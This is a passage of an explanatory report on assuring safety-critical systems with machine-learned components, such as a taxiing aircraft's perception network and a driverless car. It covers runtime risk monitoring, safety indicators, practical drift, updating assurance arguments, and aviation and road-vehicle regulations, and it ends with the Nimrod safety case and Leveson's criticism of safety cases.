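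A causal model can also be incomplete, because people build it from what they know. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain because the systems and their surroundings are complex. They therefore call for an iterative approach in which engineers are open about how strong their safety claims are. They expect their proposals to narrow the gaps only if developers combine them.

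### Setting the criterion in advance

Engineers should decide how much confidence is enough before they see the results, or they may be tempted to settle for whatever they have. Aviation software standards already do this by severity. Rushby (2017) counts the objectives that developers must meet under DO-178C:

| Design assurance level | Objectives | Objectives that need independent checking |
|---|---|---|
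| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

From level A to level C, the number of objectives falls by only 13%, but the number that need independent checking falls by three-quarters. Much of the extra confidence at level A must therefore come from independent checking. Similarly, under Assurance 2.0, even a low-risk system needs a logically sound argument, but it can use less evidence.

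A policy for a system with learned components could scale its criterion in the same way. The exposures below are for 95% confidence from testing alone, and the criteria are invented examples.

| Failure and limit | Failure-free exposure | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: lost warning of a "no entry" sign, 1 in 1,000 flight hours | 3,000 hours | Complete the full test in the stated conditions; have one outside reviewer look for defeaters |
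| Uncrewed aircraft leaves the side of the runway, 1 in a million taxis | 3 million taxis | Show each barrier's integrity with 95% confidence; test for shared failures; leave no significant doubts |
| Catastrophic: incorrect steering after landing, 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | Develop the monitor and backup to level A; have an independent team build a countercase; accept only negligible doubts; limit each expansion of service to ten times the failure-free experience so far |

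The policy should also state what happens after a failed test. If testers restart the count after each failure without changing the system, they will eventually get a clean run by luck. A system that fails once in a million taxis has about a 5% chance of completing three million without a failure, so it would probably pass within 14 attempts. Recording every attempt, and requiring a longer run after each failure, would prevent this. If developers fix the fault instead, the new version needs its own tests, and the policy should name the person who decides which of the old results still count.

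## How is the policy checked and revised once the system is operating?

Software and engineers check the policy on different timescales. During a taxi, software on the aircraft has seconds to decide whether to continue, slow down or stop. Between taxis, engineers use records from many operations, perhaps by a whole fleet, to revise the policy's probabilities and, when necessary, its mitigations and argument. Asaadi and colleagues separate these tasks because the aircraft's software requires a number it can act on, while a structured argument exists mainly to convince people. They think it makes more sense to change the argument at well-defined points between missions.

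### Estimating the risk during a taxi

The 2020 study by Asaadi and colleagues is early work on the first kind of check. They calculated an assurance measure, which is the probability that a stated property holds. The property in this study was that the taxiing aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. The aircraft cannot observe its true position directly, so they estimated its position with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities affect one another over time.

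The model divides the runway's width into nine intervals. Seven lie within 2 metres of the centreline, and the other two cover the rest of the runway on each side. The calculation has four parts:

1. Start with the probability that the aircraft was in each interval a moment ago, since it cannot jump sideways.
2. Allow for the steering that followed from the neural network's last estimates of position and heading.
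3. Take account of the current camera image. A set of 280 decision trees, trained on images with known positions, turns the image into a probability for each interval. The model relies less on an image that the outlier monitor has flagged.
4. Add up the probabilities for the seven inner intervals.

In one simulated taxi, the total was about 95%. Repeating the calculation without new images gives the two-second forecast in six steps. The forecast should become less certain with each step.

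Asaadi and colleagues treat the property as lost once the probability that the aircraft is 2 metres or more off centre reaches 0.3. The system chooses between stopping, slowing down and continuing based on such thresholds and a simple model of how likely the aircraft is to run off the side. For example, it might slow down if the aircraft is probably inside the limit but heading out of it, and stop if the aircraft has probably already crossed it.

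A lower threshold catches more violations but causes more needless stops. If these are the only two mistakes that matter, stopping at 0.3 is the best policy when missing a violation is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a needless stop. Stopping at 0.1 is best when it is nine times as bad. A ratio of 2.3 may be reasonable if a violation still leaves the aircraft well inside the runway's edge, but it would be far too low if the violation were leaving the runway.

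The threshold can also fail when the readings are unlike the data used to build the model. The model then falls back on a uniform distribution, which Asaadi and colleagues regard as an advantage. If that means equal probability for each of the nine intervals, the two outer ones together get 2/9, or 22%. This is below 0.3, so the property would be treated as still holding even though the model's output gives no information about where the aircraft is. A separate rule to slow down or stop when the probabilities are spread too evenly would prevent this.

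### What the simulator tests found

In simulator tests, the team also compared the model with the taxiing system's own position estimates. The table shows how often each was right when the aircraft was inside the 2-metre limit (sensitivity) and outside it (specificity).

| Network's training conditions | Test | System, inside | System, outside | Model, inside | Model, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
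| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 83% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 100% | 1% | 80% | 99% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 100% | 20% | 98% | 80% |

In the overcast test at midday, the model caught almost all the violations that the system missed, but it also raised a false alarm in a fifth of cases where the aircraft was inside the limit. If the aircraft were outside the limit in 100 of 10,000 images, the model would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 1,980, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. At three images a second, false alarms would come every 1.7 seconds on average. An aircraft that stopped for each one would hardly move, so the system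 would have to slow down first or wait for several alarms in a row.

Asaadi and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" about these results but acknowledge that the validation is not exhaustive. It covers five tests, all of simulated taxiing at constant speed. They had trouble getting enough useful data and had no access to the images their industry partners used to train the networks. They left checking the model's own software for future work.

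The tests also evaluate yes-or-no answers, so they do not establish that the aircraft is inside the limit 95% of the time when the model gives a 95% probability. This matters for anyone choosing a threshold. The decision trees use the same camera as the network, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both.

A later approach uses measurements from outside the camera image. In Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's study of a self-parking car, a Bayesian network uses current readings of conditions such as fog, light and speed to predict how well the object detector will perform, with a variance to show the prediction's uncertainty. This could reduce confidence in the detector before it makes a mistake, but only for conditions that engineers had thought to include.

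### Safety indicators

Between missions, engineers need to check whether each mitigation works as well as the policy assumes. Denney and Pai build these checks from measures, metrics and safety indicators. A measure is something the system or its operators can observe directly, such as the aircraft's position when the network disengages. A metric is a value calculated from measures, such as the number of failed disengagements. A safety indicator is a metric with a threshold and an exposure, such as no more than 2 failed disengagements in 10 taxi operations. Each indicator links to an event or barrier in the safety architecture, or to a claim, assumption, requirement or item of evidence.

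*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* explains that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, distinguishes leading indicators from lagging ones. Runway excursions are a lagging indicator because they are harm that has already happened. Failed disengagements are a leading indicator, and they happen often enough to be useful long before anyone could measure a rate of one excursion per million taxiing operations.

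Denney and Pai derive their limit of 2 failures in 10 from the perception failover's flight tests. Adding one standard deviation to the success rate of 0.75 gives about 0.825. They argue that a success rate between this value and 1 would confirm that the barrier is at least as good as its tests suggested. They translate this range into at least 8 successes in 10, but 0.8 is below the range, so their rule should allow only one failure in 10.

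Even the looser limit would cause many false alarms. A failover that still worked exactly 75% of the time would have three or more failures in 10 attempts about 47% of the time. One that had deteriorated to 60% would stay within the limit about 17% of the time. An indicator with so little data can prompt a review of the records, but it should not trigger a redesign by itself. Engineers could distinguish the two cases much better with a longer exposure.

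### Revising the failover's integrity

Denney and Pai then suppose that an operator relaxes the failover, so that the network stays engaged until the position deviation is larger or has lasted longer. Over the next 10 taxis in the stated conditions, the failover fails four times by the original standard.

They represent the failover's unknown probability of success with a beta distribution, a curve whose two parameters act as counts of successes and failures. Updating it only requires adding the new counts to the old ones:

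- Before: 24 successes and 8 failures, so the estimated integrity is 24/32 = 0.75.
- After: 30 successes and 12 failures, so it is 30/42 = 0.714.

They also revise the probability that the runway markings are hidden. Their earlier data were equivalent to 10 cases in 200 taxis, or 5%. They reason that the markings must have been hidden each time the failover failed, which makes 14 cases in 210, or 6.7%. Using both revised figures in the bow-tie calculation raises the estimated rate of excursions from 16 to about 24 per million taxis. The risk ratio, which is the current risk divided by the approved baseline, is 1.49. The risk category stays at 4D, or low, so checking only the category would miss the increase.

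This example shows how an update works, but its counts are inconsistent. If the markings were hidden only four times, the failover was needed four times and failed every time, so the six "successes" were taxis that did not need it. Its integrity would then be 24/36, or 0.667, and the risk ratio would be about 1.7. If the failover was needed 10 times, the markings were hidden 10 times, and the ratio would be about 2.1. A policy should therefore count demands on a barrier separately from operations, because counting taxis that did not need the barrier as successes inflates its estimated integrity.

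Most of the increase in the example also has little to do with the relaxed failover. The higher estimate for hidden runway markings raises the risk on that path by a third, and a late disengagement does not affect whether markings are hidden. The lower integrity raises the risk by only a seventh.

The small change in integrity has another cause. Adding the counts together assumes that the failover stayed the same, but the operator has just changed it, so the 32 flight tests are evidence about the old setting. The 10 new taxis alone give a success rate of 60%, although a failover that still worked 75% of the time would have about a 22% chance of failing at least four times in 10. Denney and Pai describe their statistical model as a reasonable starting point and say engineers should reconfirm its conditions as data arrive. After a deliberate change, it would be safer to give the old tests less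 weight, or none.

A large body of old evidence can hide a sudden problem. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* uses a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones in testing, or 95.7%. If it then missed 10 in a row, adding the counts would lower the estimate only to 95.3%. The proposed method instead raises confidence gradually while an indicator stays within its limit and cuts it as soon as the indicator violates that limit. The result is deliberately not a standard Bayesian probability, so it is unsuitable as a failure rate in a risk calculation. The experiment took place in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. A car on a real road would need another way to detect that it had missed one.

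### Practical drift

If the operator now also tolerates a larger offset from the centreline, emergency braking starts later. Denney and Pai put the brake's new integrity at about 0.96. They do not state its earlier value, but their results imply about 0.996, so the brake now fails ten times as often. Excursions rise to about 240 per million taxis, 15 times the baseline.

Denney and Pai call this gradual, unnoticed loss of safety margin practical drift. They compare it to keeping up with motorway traffic that is exceeding the speed limit. An aircraft with 240 excursions per million taxis has a 79% chance of completing 1,000 taxis without one, so a record without excursions is weak evidence of whether the risk has changed. The FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2022), which covers air traffic services in the US, warns against assuming that something will not happen because it has not happened before.

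To detect drift earlier, Denney and Pai suggest calculating the risk ratio at regular intervals and fitting a line to the results. A rising line is a warning even if every value is still acceptable. For a rare event, a ratio is also easier to defend than an absolute probability, because some errors in the model affect the ratio's numerator and denominator equally and cancel out.

Drift can also come from outside the system. If the airport repaints its runways less often, hidden markings become more common even though the aircraft hasn't changed. An operator can reverse a relaxed setting but may have to restrict operations when the runway has changed. People who work with the aircraft may know about relaxed settings before they show up in the data. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) notes that US rules on safety management systems call for a confidential,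 nonpunitive way for employees to report problems.

### Whether the example's numbers agree

The table compares the example's three stages with the example's own target and with the FAA manual that Denney and Pai cite for their risk categories. Denney and Pai's limit for these conditions is equivalent to 10 excursions per million taxis.

| Stage | Excursions per million taxis | Compared with baseline | Compared with limit of 10 | Category in the example | Category in the FAA manual |
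|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 16 | 1 | 1.6 times | 4D, low | 4B, medium |
| Failover relaxed | 24 | 1.5 times | 2.4 times | 4D, low | 4B, medium |
| Braking relaxed too | 240 | 15 times | 24 times | 4C, medium | 4B, medium |

Denney and Pai conclude that the last stage violates the target, but the baseline already exceeds it. They also give the last stage's risk ratio as about 10, which compares that stage with the middle one instead of the baseline their definition requires.

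The example's categories also do not match those in the FAA manual, where category B runs from one in 100,000 up to one in 1,000 per operation and so includes all three stages. The baseline would have to be about 160 times lower, below one in 10 million, to reach category D. The example's change from low to medium therefore does not occur when engineers apply the cited table.

The numbers are illustrative, and the errors do not undermine the method. But the errors are another reason to track the ratio as well as the category, because risk can rise a hundredfold within a single FAA category. They also suggest a simple check before a system enters service, which is to calculate the baseline, the target and the category from the same figures and see whether they agree.

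### Keep the metric when the barrier changes

After relaxing the failover, the operator might be tempted to redefine a failed disengagement to match the new setting. Suppose, with invented distances, that the failover originally had to act by 2 metres and now has until 3 metres. The new definition would change a disengagement at 2.5 metres from a failure to a success, so the indicator would stay green while the aircraft got closer to the edge.

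Denney and Pai therefore keep the original definition, which counts every case that breaks the old requirement, including those that also break the new one. The easiest way is to log the actual distance at each disengagement, so that engineers can apply either limit later. If a proper safety analysis justifies 3 metres, the policy can adopt a new indicator with a new baseline. The old indicator should continue alongside it for a while, so that people can compare the two periods.

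Denney and colleagues propose a rule for updating the probability of events such as hidden markings, but it can let the threshold drift upward. If the policy allows a probability of 5%, engineers expect up to 5 cases in the next 100 taxis. They recalculate the probability only if they see more, and then use it to set the next threshold. With 9 cases, the probability becomes 19/300, or 6.3%, and the next threshold is 6. If every later batch of 100 also had 9 cases, the threshold would eventually rise to 9, and 9 cases would no longer trigger a recalculation. Engineers can use the recalculated probability to estimate current risk, but they should also keep comparing it with the 5% in the approved policy.

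### When to change a mitigation, change the argument or stop

Denney and colleagues base the response on which part of the safety architecture got worse and whether the risk of harm is still below its target.

| What the data show | Risk has risen but is below the target | Risk is above the target |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and barriers are no worse than expected | The design is incomplete | Stop operating |
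| Causes are more frequent, barriers unchanged | Improve a barrier or accept the risk | Reassess; add mitigations or redesign |
| Causes unchanged, some barriers are weaker | Improve the weak barriers and reallocate the safety targets | Stop operating; reassess and redesign |
| Causes are more frequent and barriers are weaker | Improve the barriers or accept the risk | Stop operating; reassess and redesign |

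The first row is especially useful for systems with learned components. If excursions increase while every listed cause and barrier performs as expected, they must be happening in a way the architecture does not include. For the taxiing aircraft, the network might be misreading clearly visible markings. Engineers then have to find the missing hazard, because improving the listed barriers may not help.

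In the second row, the slides list reassessment as the response when risk exceeds the target, but do not mention stopping. A policy should include stopping, since the aircraft is just as unsafe when bad weather has raised the risk as when a barrier has weakened. "Accept the risk" also needs a limit, because the risk doubles if managers accept a 20% increase four times in a row. Measuring each increase from the original baseline would show the total.

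These rules need to allow for chance, because four failures in 10 taxis could be bad luck. But when the failures follow the relaxation of a setting, the operator can restore the old setting immediately while engineers collect more data. Restoring it reduces runway capacity somewhat but requires no redesign. Waiting for statistical certainty makes more sense when the proposed change is expensive or could introduce new hazards.

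Engineers may have to revise the argument even when the aircraft hasn't changed. If hidden markings occur in 6.7% of taxis, the claim that they occur in at most 5% is false, even if the total risk is acceptable. Engineers have to correct the claim and recalculate everything that depends on it. They also have to add a branch to the argument if they discover a new cause.

The FAA manual requires a similar comparison for changes to air traffic services. Each monitoring plan sets out tasks and review cycles for comparing current risk with the risk predicted at approval. Even a low-risk hazard must have at least one safety performance target. High risk is unacceptable, even when the hazard already exists.

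### Keeping the argument and the indicators consistent

An indicator helps only if someone can tell which claim it affects. Denney and Pai propose a two-way test. Engineers first build a skeleton argument from the full set of indicators and extract the indicators again, which should return exactly the original set. Next, they extract the indicators from the real argument and build a skeleton from those. The real argument may contain more reasoning than this skeleton, but it must support everything in the skeleton. The first check would reveal an indicator that matches no claim, such as a count of late disengagements when the argument never mentions disengagement.

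NASA's AdvoCATE tool has a preliminary version of these links. It imports data from simulations or sensors, calculates the indicators and shows each one in green or red beside the related claims and barriers. Denney and colleagues also colour the argument itself, using orange for uncertainty. Evidence can have a condition attached, such as that a monitored signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. The colour of a claim depends on the colours of the claims below it.

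One option is a strict rule, where one red claim turns its parent red. The other is a permissive rule, where the parent turns red only if none of its other supporting claims is green. As written, the permissive rule assigns no colour to a parent with one red claim and one green. The strict rule is better when a conclusion needs all its supporting claims, as it does for the taxiing aircraft, where good runway markings would not make up for a disconnected brake.

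### Regenerating arguments from formal models

Software can also rewrite parts of the argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. Engineers describe the robot in PRISM, a program that calculates the probability that a modelled system behaves in a given way, such as completing its route without entering a forbidden area.

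When an engineer saves the file of properties, a plugin runs PRISM, reads the results and generates a new argument for AdvoCATE. The argument has a top goal, a strategy, and one subgoal for each property, linked to that property's result. This prevents copying errors and keeps outdated results out of the argument.

The plugin cannot check whether a property means what the engineers intended. For example, one property is supposed to guarantee that critical radiation always triggers the emergency mode, but its formula requires that at some point radiation is critical while the robot is in emergency mode. A robot that ignored the first critical reading but responded to the second would satisfy the formula, and a robot that never encountered critical radiation would violate it. A regenerated argument would repeat this mistake, so a person still has to compare each formula with its claim.

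Abeywickrama and colleagues have designed a framework that covers the system's whole life, but they have built only the design-time part. In the full framework, a violated assumption or a drop in confidence would reopen the affected goals. Each goal would carry an estimate of the cost of new evidence, to help engineers decide which goals to address first. For now, people add these labels by hand and manually link the results from a second verification tool. The example has no learned components, but the researchers plan to add them. The method could already suit a conventional monitor or backup around a neural network, because engineers can describe those parts precisely enough to verify them.

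### Connecting ground control to the assurance case

Remote vehicles already send data to a ground station, so NASA researchers have used that link for assurance. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues worked with a group of rovers that map their surroundings together. One hazard is that a rover's estimate of its own position is wrong and it hits an obstacle. A filter smooths the noisy position readings but can fail when errors are very large, so the rover has two further controls to catch them. The team initially estimated that these controls would catch 99% of large errors.

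The team used the safety architecture to choose quantities to track, such as the number of position errors detected and their recent trend. They wrote the related requirements in a restricted form of English that software can translate into logic. For example, if the position quality becomes critical, it must recover to at least a low level within a second. Other tools turned these requirements into monitoring programs for the rover, and the ground control software displayed the results. In a test where people moved a rover on and off a table, the monitor reported invalid locations when the position and speed readings became implausible.

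The data do not yet update the assurance case automatically. Sljivo and colleagues plan to embed them in AdvoCATE, but until then someone has to notice a change on the ground control screen and work out which claims it affects. The quantities they track also cannot confirm the 99% figure, because a monitor cannot count the errors it misses. Engineers would need an independent record of the rover's position for at least some of its journeys. The same is true of the taxiing aircraft's failover.

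### Was an argument that needs repair ever valid?

Denney and colleagues record an objection from the traditional view of assurance cases. On this view, an assurance argument justifies putting a system into service, so if engineers have to change the argument after operation begins, it was invalid from the start. Frequent updates might then look like a way to approve systems early and justify the approval later.

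They reply that dynamic assurance is mainly meant to confirm that the system stays at its approved level of risk or improves on it. Most new data should therefore not change the argument's structure. For example, if 1,000 further demands support the claim that the failover works at least 75% of the time, engineers have more evidence for the same claim. But an argument that was sound at approval can become unsound if a supplier changes a camera or an airport changes its lighting.

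The objection is right about some repairs. If engineers add a cause that existed all along, such as a network misreading visible markings, the original argument's claim to cover every significant cause was false. The approved baseline was also wrong, so measuring later risk against it would be misleading.

A policy could record the reason for each repair to distinguish these cases. A revised number within its expected range needs no special attention. If the environment has changed, engineers should check whether the operating conditions are still right. If a mistake was present at approval, they should ask how the original reviewers missed it and whether they missed anything else. Several such mistakes in the first year would be a good reason to withdraw the approval and re-examine the whole argument.

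## What do regulators and developers require, and does the approach work in practice?

The main rules and standards for learned components, several of which are still drafts, call for developers to record most of what an assurance policy contains, though no regulator requires a document by that name. They differ in which systems they cover and how much argument the developer must provide.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

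The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. An applicant starts with a functional hazard assessment, sets safety objectives to match the severity of each hazard, and assigns an assurance level to each learned component. The applicant then lists how each component can fail, derives safety requirements, validates assumptions, and checks that the finished system meets the objectives. These steps supply most of the fields in a policy entry.

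Some of EASA's guidance addresses weaknesses like those in the runway-alignment example. EASA wants applicants to find the operating conditions where errors are unusually large, such as night landings for the example network, and then change the design, limit its use or add another mitigation. If a design relies on redundant items, applicants should check that the items' errors are uncorrelated. For three perception units, this would mean testing all of them on the same landings.

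EASA is less definite about probabilities. When a safety assessment needs a number, the network's performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode occurs. One suggested method adds a margin to the training error to allow for worse performance on new data. EASA notes that these errors are averages, so they can hide a dangerous condition. The margin may also be too large to be useful, in which case developers have to constrain the training further or change the system around the network. EASA acknowledges that connecting probabilities from machine learning with safety analysis is still hard.

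Before the system enters service, applicants must also choose metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that will show whether the design assumptions still hold. Denney and Pai's safety indicators have nearly the same elements. EASA suggests repeating the original safety analysis with in-service data to check whether the margin of safety is shrinking.

At first, EASA will accept only learned components that contain no items at level A or B. The runway-alignment system's perception units are at level A, so the system would not qualify as designed. EASA also forbids lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned component. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, interpret this strictly to mean that a network gets no reduction for being only one part of a larger system.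 EASA's wording is narrower, and might still let developers assign level C to the whole component and level A to a conventional monitor and backup around it. Applicants should settle this with EASA before they choose an architecture, because the project could not go ahead under the stricter reading.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. In September 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to specific areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but it had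 not been issued when Ryan wrote.

The 2025 proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which EASA calls levels 1 and 2. The version of the runway-alignment system without a human override would probably be level 3, advanced automation, in which people have little or no real-time role. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

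For a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) drew up questions that regulators could ask applicants, including how the validation evidence links to the safety assessment. EASA also proposed that a software tool used in an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on the output unchecked. Under that principle, a program that regenerates safety arguments would need to be qualified unless a person reviewed each new version.

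### The joint aviation standard

Aircraft makers often show compliance by following an industry standard that regulators accept, such as DO-178C for software. Since 2019, a joint committee of the European aviation standards body EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International has been preparing one for machine learning. It will be ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot still to work through. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Worked examples and other supporting material are due in June 2027.

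The draft leaves the hazard assessment to existing standards and begins when engineers allocate requirements to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing they need. Developers then manage the data, train and verify the model, and show that it keeps its performance when moved to the aircraft's hardware and software. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled data before they enter service, and developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for a level above C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has no agreed guidance for levels A and B.

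The first issue also does not cover human factors or information security, although the committee is writing separate reports on both. A team building the runway-alignment system with a human override would therefore need other guidance on the handover between pilot and machine.

Both regulators have concerns about the draft. EASA wants it in time to support its own rules. The FAA objects that the draft focuses more on how developers work than on how good the finished model is. The FAA wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics of the model: its precision, behaviour inside and outside its operating conditions, expected error, statistical confidence in its output, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

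The FAA has a point, since a team could keep perfect records of how it collected, labelled and divided its images and still deliver a network that is several times less accurate at night. However, tests of the finished network only measure its performance in the conditions tested. Testing on the images from Grant County would not show that the network might fail elsewhere, but anyone reading the record of where the images came from would easily see that other places were missing.

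### The FAA's case-by-case route

Until a standard exists, the FAA settles novel questions in "issue papers", which record what it and a particular applicant have agreed. Collins obtained an issue paper for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function uses a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing, and it is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results, and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance.

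Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude that novel learned algorithms can be certified under existing processes. The agreement is a useful but modest precedent. The network replaces an algorithm that engineers can presumably use to calculate the right answer for as many test inputs as they like. No such algorithm exists for turning a runway image into a position. A wrong altitude recommendation is also much less dangerous than a wrong steering command. The Overarching Properties are another possible means of compliance, but the evidence for using them on learned components still comes mainly from research examples.

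### Road vehicles and defence

The argument is more central for automated road vehicles. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that carmakers' established standards cover hardware and software faults and functions that are inadequate for their task, but are not enough for highly automated driving. UL 4600 also requires a safety case. Its third edition, from March 2023, extended it to autonomous trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

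UL 4600 has long lists of prompts on what a safety case should consider. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add items relevant to their own vehicle and its operating conditions. Answering every prompt therefore does not by itself show that the vehicle is safe. This approach is sensible for systems whose hazard lists may keep growing, but it leaves more for the developer and the assessor to judge.

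ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, focuses on the machine-learned parts of a vehicle. ISO's listing for the draft includes deriving safety requirements, checking that data are good and complete, limiting failures through the system's architecture, and gathering evidence for an assurance argument. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. In February 2026, ISO moved it to the stage for documents to be revised.

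The US defence framework is a non-binding proposal from 2025. It also centres on an argument, and it includes a formal step in which stakeholders review and accept the assurance case before the system enters service. Developers must assess risks, but they choose the method. Kapusta and colleagues want a single process because separate reviews can all miss the same hazard. For example, a safety board may confirm that a robot's machinery is reliable without asking whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously, and security testers may miss this danger because they are looking for ordinary software flaws. Kapusta and colleagues accept that projects will need more detailed instructions before they can apply the framework.

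| Framework | Status in December 2026 | Hazards | Allocation | Assumptions | Argument for sufficiency | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, 2024 | In use; rules still proposed | Functional hazard assessment | Down to each learned component | Define and validate | Final check against safety objectives | Metrics, thresholds and periods |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | From existing standards | Requirements for each learned component | Mostly from existing standards | Objectives graded by assurance level | Mostly left to other rules |
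| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Required | Within the safety case | Within the safety case | Safety case | Safety indicators |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024; due for revision | From vehicle-level analysis | Requirements for the AI system | Within the argument | Assurance argument | Covers deployment |
| US defence framework | Proposal, 2025 | Required; method left open | Records AI components and their interactions | Defined scope of operation | Assurance case that stakeholders accept | Monitoring and reassessment |

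The aviation documents define allocation most precisely, while the road vehicle and defence documents require a more explicit argument. A developer can satisfy any of them with several separate documents, but a company that sells the same perception component for aircraft and road vehicles would save effort by keeping one linked record and extracting what each regulator or assessor needs.

### Objectives without a prescribed process

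The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, takes a less prescriptive approach. SCSC (2022) lists assurance objectives for autonomous systems at three levels. The platform level covers what the whole vehicle or product should do, the architecture level covers how it tolerates faults, and the computation level covers the algorithms, software and hardware.

A prescribed process specifies the activities developers must carry out and the documents they must produce. AMLAS, for instance, has six stages. The club's objectives instead describe what should be true at the end. One is that the system tolerates operational inputs inconsistent with its training. For the runway-alignment system, engineers could try to meet this objective with an input filter and a backup sensor, or with a network that gives reliable uncertainty estimates. The club suggests methods for each objective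 but doesn't require them, and developers can reorganise the objectives to fit their own design or company.

With this freedom, developers have to justify how they interpret the guidance, which often uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable". They must provide evidence that they have met each objective or argue that it needs only light treatment in their project. Two companies could therefore follow the same guidance and do very different amounts of work. Reviewers need enough expertise to judge whether a developer has a good reason for treating an objective lightly or merely finds it convenient.

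The club changed some of the objectives after people tried them on projects. For example, it clarified the objective for developers to define acceptably safe behaviour for the platform, then dropped another that had become unnecessary. But in 2022 it said the objectives had a much stronger basis in theory than in practice and were not yet "proven through use".

### Approvals so far

The FAA relied on a safety architecture when it approved NASA's drone flights beyond their pilots' sight, although the safety case did not depend on a learned component. The approval is good evidence that bow-tie diagrams and a structured argument can help a regulator reach a decision, but it provides little evidence about whether the same method can justify trust in a neural network.

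Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, depends heavily on learned components. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò and colleagues (2025) describe how it decides whether a new software release is ready. They treat the decision as an assessment of the residual risk in a particular deployment, and give criteria that other developers could apply to different technology. They also discuss how a company should organise the final decision, and warn that the criteria work only alongside sound safety management.

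Waymo's approach fits the idea of deciding in advance what would be sufficient, and it applies to each release rather than once to the vehicle. A safety case for a release would need the actual results and thresholds as well as the published method. Outsiders can compare Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers. A good record would support the claim that the cars are safe, but it could not show how much the approval criteria contributed, because the record also depends on the sensors Waymo chose, how it trained the networks and where it allows the cars to drive.

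### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

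The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed, and so missed the fire hazard. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it handed the work over.

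BAE Systems already knew about those hazards, so a database that could list them in seconds would not have been enough. The customer also needed to ask how many hazards were unresolved and refuse to accept the case until it had an answer. Independent review failed as well, because QinetiQ endorsed work it had not properly examined.

The operator of the taxiing aircraft could make the same mistake by treating 1,000 taxis without an excursion as proof of safety, when such a record is only weak evidence. A developer could also treat millions of simulated miles as proof that a car is safe and then write the hazard analysis to support that conclusion.

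Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. He recommended calling them "risk cases", to keep attention on what could go wrong, and making them short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. He also wanted the people who operate and know the system to be closely involved in writing them.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis, thinks the approach itself is flawed, not just its execution. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and can nearly always find some. She wants engineers to assume that the system is unsafe and look for ways it could cause harm.

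Two engineers could honestly report different results for the taxiing network. One trying to prove that it works might test it only on normal taxiing, while one trying to prove that it fails would also test it beyond the 2-metre limit and find the violations it misses.

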